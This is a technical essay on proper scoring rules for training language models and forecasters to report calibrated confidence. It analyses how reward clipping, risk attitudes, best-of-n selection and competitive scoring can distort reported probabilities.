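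Tan and colleagues trained with this equal-weight reward, the Brier–log hybrid. Accuracy was close to that of correctness-only training on most datasets, but on DeepMath it was 33% on easy questions and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53% and 42%. Under this reward, an honest attempt always scores higher on average than an answer sure to be wrong, so the drop in accuracy isn't hacking in the theorem's sense. The heavy penalty for overconfidence may have discouraged attempts before the model's confidences became accurate. A model that claims 90% confidence when its chance of being correct is 40% averages −0.48, compared with −0.09 under correctness plus Brier.

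A trainer may want the model to give up on questions below some threshold. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting R(t, 1) from the reward for right answers and R(t, 0) from the reward for wrong ones, so that V starts to rise at t. But with correctness plus Brier, an honest attempt then has an expected reward of (q − t)² and an answer certain to be wrong gets t², so giving up is better until q reaches 2t, rather than t. A more transparent method is to leave the reward alone and give a fixed reward for an explicit "I don't know". An honest attempt gets q² on average, so a fixed reward of 0.25 makes abstaining better when q is below 50%.

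### Training the answer and the confidence separately

The incentive to give wrong answers disappears if the confidence score has no effect on how the answer is trained. The trainer can use a separate classifier, freeze the answer as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, or apply the correctness reward only to the answer and the proper score only to the confidence. Any proper score then works, including the log score, and the trainer doesn't need to find a safe weight.

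Separate training also avoids a less obvious drawback of a joint reward. Under correctness plus Brier, a right answer with confidence p receives 2p more reward than a wrong answer with the same confidence. At 5% confidence, the difference is only 0.1. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% increases the expected reward by 0.0075, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases it by 0.0925. Under correctness alone, both improvements increase it by 0.05. The joint reward never rewards the model for answering wrongly, but it gives little reward for progress on the hardest questions. In Tan and colleagues' table, the jointly trained model's accuracy is one to two points below that of correctness-only training on BigMath's hard questions and on DeepMath, which fits this explanation but may also be chance.

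The drawback of separate training is that the confidence may carry over less well to new kinds of questions, where RLCR did better than separate classifiers. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's advantage:

- It reasons about its uncertainty in writing before it states a confidence.
- Its confidence has to keep adjusting during training as its answers improve.
- It can judge an answer using the same internal representations that produced it.

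A classifier trained on a finished model's answers lacks the second advantage and, because it is a separate network, the third. Freezing the answer within a single model keeps the shared representations, but training the confidence then doesn't improve the answers. Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately within one output could keep all three advantages. However, both still depend on the same parameters, so training the confidence can change the answers as a side effect, even though it no longer rewards wrong ones.

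## What an agent reports when it cannot represent the truth

Under every strictly proper rule, the best report for a question is its true probability, q. But an agent that uses the same parameters for thousands of questions may be unable to report q for each one. It then has to compromise between questions, and the best compromise can depend on the rule.

Suppose three equally common weather situations lead to rain with probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The agent can distinguish only two groups of situations, so two of the three must share a report. For any given report, the expected score is linear in the true probability of rain, so a group's average score depends only on its average probability. Every proper rule therefore makes that average the best report for the group, and the choice of rule affects only which situations are best grouped together.

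The table gives the expected score lost relative to reporting the truth, summed over the three situations. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) derives the rule in the last row from boosting, a method that combines many simple models.

| Rule | Group 0 with 0.2 (reports 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) | Group 0.2 with 0.5 (reports 0, 0.35, 0.35) |
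|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Brier | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Log | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| Boosting | 0.400 | 0.108 |

The spherical and Brier scores favour grouping the two lowest probabilities, while the log and boosting rules favour isolating the impossible event. Both groupings give perfectly calibrated reports, so the expected calibration error (ECE) can't distinguish between them. Grouping 0 with 0.5 is worst under all four rules.

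The difference comes from the weight each rule gives to decision thresholds. Grouping 0 with 0.2 misleads only traders whose thresholds for covering their stalls lie between 0 and 0.2, and grouping 0.2 with 0.5 misleads only those with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it rewards the agent more for separating 0.2 from 0.5, the pair with the wider range between them. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 21 at 0.05 and 4.4 at 0.35, so it rewards the agent more for separating 0 from 0.2.

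Which agent is more useful depends on what the trader pays to cover her stall. If covering it costs 0.05, the log-trained agent's reports let her skip it exactly when rain is impossible, while the Brier-trained agent's reports lead her to pay every day. If covering it costs 0.3, the Brier-trained agent is more useful, because the log-trained agent reports 0.35 when the chance of rain is only 0.2, and she wastes money on covering the stall.

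Buja and colleagues recommend "tailoring" the rule, which means concentrating its weight around the threshold at which someone will act. They expect this to help most with models that are too simple to fit the true probabilities, such as linear ones, and less with flexible models. Boosting is their example of a flexible method. They think it succeeds even though its rule gives each threshold t a weight proportional to (t(1 − t))^(−3/2), which emphasises extreme thresholds even more than the log score does.

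### When the reports are not calibrated

The agent in the example can at least choose any report for each group. Many learners have less freedom, and a proper score can then favour reports that aren't calibrated. For example, logistic regression passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with one input, x. The event never happens when x is below −1 and always happens when x is above 1. Half of the cases lie in between, where the event has a 50% chance.

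The curve with the best log score is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)). It reports 70% at x = 0.58, where the true probability is 50%, and its average gap from the true probability is about 0.12. A constant report of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its average log score is −0.693, compared with −0.424 for the curve. The curve should score better because it is much more informative. Błasiok and colleagues note that the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, nevertheless describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it optimizes the log score.

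Changing every report between 19% and 81% to 50%, and the rest to 0% or 100%, would make this model calibrated and more accurate. Błasiok and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strictly proper score, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its reports would improve its expected score. For example, if it rains on half of the days with a 70% forecast, replacing 70% with 50% improves the score. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and assigns a report to each, can make any such replacement, so it should end up calibrated even if its groups are crude.

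A neural network can't easily make abrupt replacements, so their main theorem considers only gentle ones. Let y be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let η(p) be an adjustment to the report p. The adjustment is gentle if it changes no faster than p itself. The theorem relates two quantities:

- The post-processing gap, Δ, is the largest improvement in the average Brier score that a gentle adjustment can achieve.
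- The smooth calibration error, C, is the largest average of (y − p)·η(p) over gentle functions η with values between −1 and 1.

For any predictor and any population of cases,

C² ≤ Δ ≤ 2C.

Adding η(p) to the reports improves the average Brier score by twice the average of (y − p)·η(p), minus the average of η(p)². The first term is at most 2C, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, take the function η that achieves C and add C·η(p) to the reports, which improves the score by at least 2C² − C² = C². Restricting the adjusted reports to the range from 0 to 1 cannot worsen the score.

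An agent that always reports 0.9 for events with a probability of 0.7 has C = 0.2 and Δ = 0.04, so the lower bound is exact. The square root makes the guarantee fairly weak, since C can be as high as 0.1 even if no gentle adjustment gains more than 0.01. The log score has a similar bound, but the adjustments are made to the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) instead of to p. If none of these can gain more than 0.02, C is at most 0.1.

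A small C doesn't guarantee a small ECE. Suppose an agent reports 0.49 and 0.51 equally often, and the event never happens after the lower report and always happens after the higher one. Its ECE is 0.49, but C is only about 0.005, because moving each report by 0.01 to 0.5 would make the agent perfectly calibrated. That change would also discard all the information in the reports. The theorem shows that a predictor is close to a calibrated one, but the calibrated one may be much less informative than a user wants.

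### Older and current networks

Błasiok and colleagues use the theorem to explain why some networks trained on the log score have been well calibrated and others overconfident. They cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, as evidence that the image classifiers of that period were poorly calibrated, although earlier, much smaller networks had been well calibrated.

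The theorem applies only when no adjustment would improve the score on the whole population, but training improves the score on a particular dataset. The image classifiers of that period fit small datasets perfectly. A network that labels every training image correctly can always improve its training score by raising its confidence toward 100%, even if it mislabels a tenth of new images. Newer networks train on so much data that a better training score usually means a better score on new data too.

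Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, not a proof. They argue that a few extra layers could carry out any gentle adjustment, so the developer of a leading network would already have obtained any improvement it offers. They also prove that, when training penalizes complexity and adding an adjustment raises the penalty by at most λ, the predictor with the best penalized Brier score has C of at most √λ. It is still a conjecture that ordinary neural-network training behaves like this penalized version.

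The language-model evidence they cite dates from 2020 and 2023, and their explanation applies to probabilities that training scores directly. Training for correctness alone doesn't score the confidence a model states in words, so that confidence may still be easy to improve. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* cites papers from 2026 that found language models overconfident before and after reinforcement learning.

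Training an agent with a proper reward for its stated confidence can still leave easy improvements to its score. The smallest model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained with a log-score reward separated right answers from wrong ones well but was poorly calibrated. It could state only eleven confidence levels, and replacing each with the observed frequency of right answers at that level would probably have improved its score. Anyone with held-out questions can test for such improvements by fitting an adjustment to the stated confidences on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest.

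The benefit of adjusting a model's reports also depends on the population of questions. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was much better calibrated on its training task than on unfamiliar datasets, so adjusting its reports might gain almost nothing on the training task and a good deal on the other datasets. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting model, which saw each training question only once, comes closer to the favourable case.

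### Unequal penalties for over- and underconfidence

Tan and colleagues study a family of rewards that treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. If the true probability is q and the report is too high by δ, the expected loss is

∫₀^δ s·w(q + s) ds,

where w is the rule's weight on thresholds. If the report is too low by δ, w(q − s) replaces w(q + s). Overstating therefore costs less than understating when w falls as the threshold rises, and more when w rises.

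Their "Overconfidence-k" rewards have weights proportional to 1/(1/k + t), which decrease as the threshold t increases. The "Underconfidence-k" rewards have weights proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − t), which increase with t. In both families, a larger k means a stronger bias. The table gives the expected reward lost when the chance of being right is 50%.

| Reward | Weight as the threshold rises | Loss from reporting 70% | Loss from reporting 30% |
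|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Zero throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | Falls | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence-4 | Falls | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Correctness + Brier | Constant | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | Rises | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Brier–log hybrid | Rises | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The log score doesn't fit on this spectrum, because its weight rises towards both 0 and 1. It penalizes an error towards the nearer extreme more than an equal error towards 50%.

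All the rewards in the table except correctness alone are strictly proper, so an agent that can report q should do so, however asymmetric the reward is. If a model thinks its chance of being right is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, its best report is 60% under every strictly proper rule, because the expected reward is linear in that chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its chance has an incentive to err on the side with the smaller penalty, but a model that maximizes its expected reward has no such incentive.

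The asymmetry does matter if the agent can't fully control its report. Suppose q is 0.7 and the agent's reports land 0.1 above or 0.1 below its target, equally often. The best target is then 0.70 under correctness plus Brier, 0.71 under Overconfidence-4 and 0.67 under the hybrid. A similar bias can arise when a model's limited capacity forces it to accept errors on some questions to reduce them on others.

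Tan and colleagues measured each trained model's bias as its accuracy minus its average confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, Qwen3-4B on two and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, on one. The biases mostly followed the order of the spectrum. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was the exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted outputs. They also sampled only two answers per test question there, instead of the sixteen they used elsewhere.

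These results don't show that the asymmetry caused the trend, because the size of the penalties also varies along the spectrum. The penalty for reporting 70% instead of 50% is about an eighth as large under Overconfidence-1000 as under correctness plus Brier. Correctness-only training has no asymmetry, yet it produced the most overconfident models. A weak penalty may fail to correct a model that starts out overconfident. Correctness plus Brier and the hybrid have penalties of more similar size, and Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated with both on BigMath. The asymmetry may therefore matter little once the penalty is strong enough.

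Tan and colleagues suggest that moving along the spectrum could help a trainer trade calibration against accuracy when a model has limited capacity or is hard to train. Their accuracy results partly support this. On DeepMath's easy questions, accuracy was 53% with Overconfidence-4, 51% with correctness plus Brier, 49% with Underconfidence-4 and 33% with the hybrid. But on BigMath, Underconfidence-4 was the most accurate at every difficulty level, by small margins.

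### Reports limited to a few values

Some agents can tell questions apart but can report only certain probabilities, such as multiples of 10%. Tan and colleagues prove that under a proper reward, the best report is either the closest allowed value below q or the closest one above it, though not always the nearer of the two.

Let a and b be neighbouring allowed values, with a below b. Moving from a to b changes the expected score by

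∫ₐᵇ w(t)·(q − t) dt.

The agent should therefore switch from a to b when q exceeds the weighted average of the thresholds between them. Suppose a model can report only 10%, 50% or 90%. It should switch from 50% to 90% when its chance of being right passes 67.5% under the spherical score, 70% under the Brier score, 73% under the log score and 75% under the hybrid. A model with a 72% chance of being right should thus report 90% under the spherical and Brier scores and 50% under the log and hybrid scores.

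The choice of end points matters most under the log score. If the allowed values are multiples of 10% and include 100%, a wrong answer reported at 100% gets an infinite penalty, so the model should report 100% only when it is certain. It should report 90% whenever its chance of being right is at least about 85.5% but below 100%. Under the Brier score, it should switch from reporting 90% to reporting 100% when that chance reaches 95%. Tan and colleagues avoided infinite penalties by asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 and mapping it to a value between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

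With a fine scale like that one, rounding does little harm, because the best report is never further from q than the gap between neighbouring values. With a coarse scale, even an ideal agent can be badly calibrated. If every question has a 72% chance of a right answer, a report of 50% is off by 22 points and a report of 90% is off by 18. A user can correct this by replacing each stated value with how often answers given that value were right, but can't recover the distinctions the agent lost in rounding.

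### Log, Brier and spherical training compared

An agent may also miss the truth because training hasn't reached it yet, and agents learn faster under some rules than others. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained translation and summarization models from scratch with each of the three standard rules, applied to one token at a time. On all three datasets, the models trained with the log score learned fastest and produced the best text, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score.

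Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score's larger gradient early in training may be part of the reason, and a calculation supports this. A network computes a number for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If it starts by giving V tokens equal probability, the slope of the score with respect to the correct token's logit is close to 1 for the log score, 1/√V for the spherical score and 2/V for the Brier score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these slopes are about 1, 0.006 and 0.00006, in the same order as the learning speeds. Shao and colleagues also note that their training settings were originally chosen for the log score, which may have put the other two at a disadvantage.

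For a yes/no event, the average slope with respect to the log-odds is w(p)·p(1 − p)·(q − p). For the log score, this reduces to q − p. If a classifier reports 99% for events with a 50% chance, the slope is −0.49 under the log score and about −0.01 under the Brier score. An extremely overconfident network may therefore be slow to recover under the Brier score, even though the true probability is still the best report. This analysis applies when the program differentiates the score directly, not when it uses a policy gradient.

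The log score's advantage in Shao and colleagues' experiments didn't extend to later training. They report substantial improvements from switching the training loss from the log score to the Brier or spherical score, including in instruction tuning of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But they judged the models by the quality of their text, so the results don't show which rule gives better-calibrated probabilities.

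They also found that the Brier and spherical scores can be too flat near the optimum for a model to learn small probabilities. In their example, one of 100 labels has a probability of 90.1% and the others have 0.1% each. Reporting 100% for the likely label lowers the expected score by an infinite amount under the log score, by 0.0099 under the Brier score and by less than 0.0001 under the spherical score. They had to add a logarithmic term for labels with very low probabilities so that the score would reward the model enough for spreading its probability.

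In Ye and colleagues' results for stated forecasts with AlphaBet without group normalization, the agent trained with the Brier score did slightly better than the one trained with the log score, even when both were measured by the log score. The log-trained agent also produced a few more unreadable forecasts, which could account for the gap. Based on Buja and colleagues' argument, we would expect a difference this small for a flexible model.

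## What clipped rewards and attitudes to risk do to reports

The log score's infinite penalties cause a practical problem in training. A single one makes the average reward of its whole group infinite too, and the training program can't compute an update from it. Trainers who use the log score therefore limit it in some way. Some limit the report before scoring it, while others put a floor under the reward. The two look almost the same in code, but a floor under the reward can make a false claim of certainty the best report. (PPO's ratio clipping, which limits the size of an update, is a separate matter.)

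### Limiting the report

Bani-Harouni and colleagues score any confidence above 99.9% as if it were 99.9%, and any confidence below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%. Between those limits the log score is unchanged. Beyond them all reports tie, so an agent with a 99.95% chance of being right has no reason to prefer 99.95% to 100%, but it also gains nothing by exaggerating. The clipping replaces the two ends of the convex curve G with straight lines, which leaves the rule proper but no longer strictly proper. Bani-Harouni and colleagues consider the effect negligible if the limits are close enough to 0 and 1. (The formula in their paper omits the limit on high confidences, although their text includes it. Without that limit, a wrong answer stated with full confidence would still get an infinite penalty.)

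Their models could state only whole numbers from 0 to 10, so no two of the allowed reports tied. But the limit, which programmers add for numerical reasons, still affected when a model should say 10. Moving from 9 to 10 changes the score by ln(0.999/0.9) = 0.104 if the answer is right and by ln(0.001/0.1) = −4.605 if it is wrong, so the model should say 10 when its chance of being right exceeds 97.8%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a limit of one in a million before computing log scores, which would raise that threshold to 99.1%.

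The limit can also remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* suggests clipping confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203. This has the same effect as the lowest allowed confidence in the paper's experiment with a down-weighted log score. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had already described a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in 1966.

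Clipping does give up some of the log score's sensitivity to very small probabilities, which is a reason that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives for using it. An alternative is to choose a rule whose penalties are finite to begin with. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses a family of rules that weight each decision threshold t by

t^(α−1)·(1 − t)^(β−1).

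This is the log score when α and β are both 0, and half the Brier score when both are 1. Any positive α and β give a strictly proper rule with bounded penalties. When both are 0.5, for example, the largest penalty is about 1.57, but the rule still weights a threshold of 1% five times as heavily as one of 50%.

### Limiting the reward

When Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet with the log score, they scored any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, so the reward never fell below −6.91. They show that this rule isn't proper. An agent that reports 100% and 0% for two outcomes is scored as if it had reported 100% and 0.1%. Those probabilities add up to 100.1%, and no honest report gets the extra 0.1%.

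Ye and colleagues' counterexample covers cases where the likelier outcome has a true probability above 99.9%, but the problem starts slightly lower. If that outcome has probability q and the score is clipped at −L, claiming certainty earns −(1 − q)·L on average, while reporting q honestly earns q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). With L = 5 and q = 0.99, claiming certainty earns −0.050 and honesty earns −0.056. At q = 0.95, claiming certainty earns −0.250 and honesty earns −0.199, so honesty is better. The table shows where claiming certainty becomes the better choice.

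| Floor under the log score | Probabilities that the floor affects | Certainty beats honesty when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −6.91 | Below 0.1% | 99.7% |
| −5 | Below 0.7% | 98.2% |
| −2 | Below 13.5% | 69% |
| −1 | Below 36.8% | Always better |

With any floor above −2 ln 2 (about −1.386), the agent maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty about everything, even a coin toss. The incentive is also large enough for a learner to detect. With a floor of −5 and a true probability of 0.99, the advantage of claiming certainty reaches twice its standard error after about 180 similar events.

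A reward floor of −1 was common in early deep reinforcement learning. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained agents on Atari games whose scores had very different scales. They capped positive rewards at 1 and negative ones at −1 so that the same training settings would work for every game. The effect of that cap on a proper score depends on the score's scale. The Brier score as defined here never goes below −1, so the cap does nothing. On Brier's original scale, which Ye and colleagues use, the score goes down to −2. Capping it at −1 gives reporting certainty an average of −(1 − q), compared with −2q(1 − q) for an honest report, so reporting certainty is better for every q above 0.5.

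Rescaling avoids this problem because it doesn't change which report is best. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescale their reward to the range from −1 to 1 instead of clipping it. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score without a floor for their main runs, so the problem affects only their log-score comparison.

A floor on reported probabilities does more harm when there are more outcomes. Suppose a favourite has a 98.2% chance of winning and each of nine rivals has 0.2%. With a floor at 0.001, reporting 100% for the favourite earns −0.124 on average and honesty earns −0.130. With a single rival, the favourite would need a 99.7% chance before claiming certainty earned more than honesty. The floor adds 0.001 for each rival, so with nine rivals the claim of certainty gets credit for a total of 100.9%. The trainer can fix this by raising every reported probability to at least 0.001, dividing by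 the new total so that the probabilities add up to one, and only then taking the logarithm. In the nine-rival example, claiming certainty then earns −0.133, which is less than honesty earns.

### Risk aversion and risk seeking

A floor on the reward penalises a bad forecast less than the unclipped log score does. People, by contrast, often dread a large loss more than its size warrants. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), a paper on training people to forecast, speculates that the log score's occasional huge losses could make them too afraid to state high confidence. Winkler and Murphy had analysed the general problem in *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970).

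Suppose that an agent values a score s at u(s), its utility, and maximizes the average of u(s) instead of the average score. For a smooth proper rule, setting the slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × [u′(S(p, 1)) / u′(S(p, 0))].

The odds of the report equal the odds of the true probability times a ratio of marginal utilities, which is the value of a slightly better score if the event happens divided by its value if the event doesn't. The curvature of the scoring rule cancels out of this formula. A risk-averse agent cares most about improving its worst scores. An agent that reports a high probability scores worst if the event doesn't happen, so a risk-averse agent lowers a high report and a risk-seeking agent raises it.

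The standard example is exponential utility, where u′(s) = e^(−as). The number a is positive for a risk-averse agent, negative for a risk-seeking one and zero for one that cares only about the average. With the log score, the ratio equals the odds of the report to the power −a, so

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)]^(1/(1 + a)).

At a = 1 the agent takes the square root of the odds, and at a = −0.5 it squares them.

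| True probability | Log score, a = 1 | Brier score, a = 1 | Log score, a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.604 | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.825 | 0.988 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.975 | 0.9999 |

The same risk aversion distorts Brier-scored reports less because Brier scores vary less. More generally, multiplying a score by k has the same effect as multiplying the risk-aversion coefficient a by k. This conflicts with the earlier remedy for side payments, which was to give the score a large weight. If a forecaster is both risk averse and eager to sound confident, a larger weight reduces the distortion from her eagerness but increases the distortion from her caution.

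At a = −1, the utility of a log score is e^(ln p) = p, which is the linear score, so the agent claims certainty. Group normalization also gave the update the slope of the linear score when reports were close together, so in that case dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect as a strong taste for risk.

A plain policy gradient weights each reward by its size, so it is risk-neutral whatever the model writes about its feelings. Some trainers change this to avoid disasters. A common risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share α of results. Suppose α is one half and a trainer applies this objective to the possible outcomes of a single event. An unlikely outcome then counts for twice its probability, up to a limit. If the event has a 90% chance of happening, the agent acts as if it had a 20% chance of not happening, and reports 80%. If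 the true probability is anywhere between 25% and 75%, the agent reports 50%, because any other report lowers the average reward in the worst half of outcomes. These results hold for all three standard scoring rules.

When the objective is applied to the scores from a batch of different questions, it ignores differences among scores above some cutoff. If the cutoff for the log score is −0.5, raising a report above e^(−0.5), or about 61%, adds no reward when the event happens and lowers the reward when it doesn't. The agent then reports 61% for every event at least that likely, so an objective chosen to prevent overconfident errors can produce the same report for a likely event and a nearly certain one.

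### Keeping the best of several samples

Some programs train a model by sampling several outputs, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model to imitate it. This works well when the reward depends on skill alone, but the highest score among several forecasts partly reflects luck.

Suppose a model forecasts the same event at 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, and the true probability is 0.7. If the event happens, 1.0 scores best. If it doesn't, 0.6 scores best. A program that keeps only the best-scoring report therefore never keeps 0.7, even though 0.7 has the highest average score. This happens under any strictly proper rule, because the report that gave the actual outcome the highest probability always scores best. A contest that rewards only the top forecaster encourages similar risk-taking.

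Repeating the procedure makes the problem worse. Suppose the model learns to make each report exactly as often as the program kept it, and then the program samples again. With two or three samples per round, the model eventually reports 1.0 every time. With sixteen, it settles at reporting 1.0 about 70% of the time and 0.6 about 30% of the time. If its initial reports had covered the whole scale, it would end up reporting 1.0 on about 70% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Averaging the reports from many attempts could recover the true probability, but any single report would be badly overconfident.

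Keeping only the best of several attempts can also make a model overconfident in its own answers. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and the program keeps the best of sixteen attempts under the correctness-plus-Brier reward. At least one attempt is right 99.7% of the time, and the program then keeps the right answer with the highest stated confidence. The model therefore learns to state high confidence from examples that are nearly all right, although a single attempt may still be wrong most of the time when someone uses the model.

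Selection does much less harm when each candidate's score is an average over many events. A trainer who compares saved versions of a model on thousands of held-out questions is mostly comparing the versions' skill, because luck largely averages out.

### Remedies and their use in training

If the payer knows the agent's utility function u, she can pay u⁻¹(S) instead of S, so that the agent values each payment at the original score. This is rarely practical with people, whose attitudes to risk are hard to measure. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid having to measure these attitudes by using the score to set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. With the Brier score, a forecaster who reports p could win with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. Anyone who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning,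 however she feels about risk. If the true probability is 0.9, an honest report wins 91% of the time, and the cautious report of 0.75 wins 88.8% of the time. The method needs a bounded score, so it can't use the log score without clipping.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under the lottery than under ordinary quadratic scoring. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people still misreported systematically under the lottery, generally toward the middle of the scale. Giving participants information about the incentives led to more false reports, although it should have helped anyone trying to maximize their chance of winning. Most participants also failed to pick the theoretically best option when they chose directly among the payment schemes. The lottery removes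 one reason to misreport, but people may misunderstand it or respond to something else.

These findings about people don't transfer directly to a policy gradient, whose updates don't depend on understanding the reward. The lottery does transfer, because when a reward has only two values, almost any later processing that treats each reward separately preserves the incentive to report honestly. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 leaves rewards of 0 and 1 unchanged, and a utility function changes only the size of the prize. But for a plain policy gradient, the lottery just adds noise. With a true probability of 0.9, it raises the variance of an honest report's reward from 0.058 to 0.082. It also doesn't fix group normalization, since the spread of the lottery results still depends on whether the event happened.

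A lottery can also cover the answer and the confidence together. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a decision system that uses the model's answer only if the stated confidence is at least some threshold t. The system then scores 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and it scores 0 if it abstains. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this score is exactly half the correctness-plus-Brier reward used in RLCR. Adding t to the score in every case turns it into a lottery:

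1. The program draws t at random between 0 and 1.
2. If the stated confidence is at least t, the model wins a point when its answer is right.
3. Otherwise, it wins a point with probability t, whatever its answer.

A model that reports confidence p and has a chance q of being right wins with probability pq + (1 − p²)/2, which is highest at p = q. An honest model therefore wins with probability (1 + q²)/2, so it still wins more often when its answers are more likely to be right.

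The same idea helps a trainer who wants to imitate good samples. She can keep each forecast independently, with a probability equal to its Brier score plus one, instead of keeping only the best in each group. If the true probability is 0.7, she keeps reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 in 78%, 79% and 70% of cases, respectively. Imitating the kept samples shifts the model toward 0.7. The shift is slow, but it no longer depends on which extreme report happened to match the outcome.

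Another approach keeps the payment rule and corrects the reports afterwards. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first observe what people report for events with known probabilities. If someone reports 75% for events with a 90% chance, the experimenter later reads her 75% as 90%. For a trained model, the equivalent is an adjustment fitted on held-out questions. This can correct the distortions in the table above, because each true probability there leads to a different report. But it can't correct the distortion from a reward floor of −2, because an agent that follows its incentives then reports 100% whether the true probability is 70% or 99%. In that case, the trainer has to change the reward and train the model again.

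## What several reporters do when they are scored together

A trainer with several forecasting agents might reward each one for beating the others, give a prize to the best, reward them as a team, or let them take turns revising a shared forecast. All four arrangements can use the same proper scoring rule, but they differ in how one agent's score affects another's reward. Under some of them, an agent can expect less reward for reporting its probabilities honestly than for misreporting them.

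### Paying for the difference from the others

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, centre each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

S(pᵢ, outcome) − [1/(n − 1)]·Σⱼ≠ᵢ S(pⱼ, outcome).

These payments add up to zero, so the scheme costs the payer nothing. The second term doesn't depend on pᵢ, so the honest report is still best, even if the forecaster thinks a rival knows more than she does. When a policy gradient method takes several outputs from one model and subtracts their mean reward from each output's reward, the result is the same payment times a constant, with the outputs as the competitors.

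Other ways of comparing forecasters can remove the incentive to report honestly. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn against dividing each score by the sum of all scores. Suppose a forecaster believes 90%, her only rival reports 50%, and the payer adds one to each Brier score so that it runs from 0 to 1. If she receives her score divided by the sum of both scores, her best report is about 79%. The sum is smaller when the unlikely outcome occurs, so a given improvement in her score raises her share more.

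Kilgour and Gerchak's result assumes the other reports are fixed. If the forecaster reports first and her only rival copies her, both get the same score and her payment is zero whatever she says. If she can mislead a rival, she has a reason to do so. When the true probability is 70%, persuading her only rival to report 30% instead of 70% raises her average payment by 0.16 under the Brier score, with no change in her own report. Relative scores are therefore safest when the agents report simultaneously and can't send one another messages.

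### Giving one prize to the best forecaster

Most real forecasting contests reward only the leaders. Suppose two contestants both believe an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the better score wins. If both report 60%, they tie and each wins half the time. If one reports 70% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Her rival can then report 80%, and they keep exaggerating until both report 100%.

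Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study forecasters who care about both their score and their performance relative to a rival. They find that these forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. In the example above, moving from 60% to 61% lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 but raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, so even a small bonus for winning can outweigh the loss in score.

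With more contestants, the reports split. Suppose ten contestants believe 60%, and ties are broken at random. If six of them report 100% and four report 0%, each wins a tenth of the time, and none can do better by changing her report. An honest report of 60% would never win. The average of the ten reports is still 60%, so someone who sees them all can recover the shared belief, but no single report reveals it. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts do better than simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

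Adding events doesn't necessarily help. If two contestants would submit identical forecasts for 100 events, one of them can pick an event that both consider 90% likely, report 91%, and win the whole contest 90% of the time. She can do this if she knows her rival's forecasts, and a good guess may be enough. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball run by the data-science platform Kaggle. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

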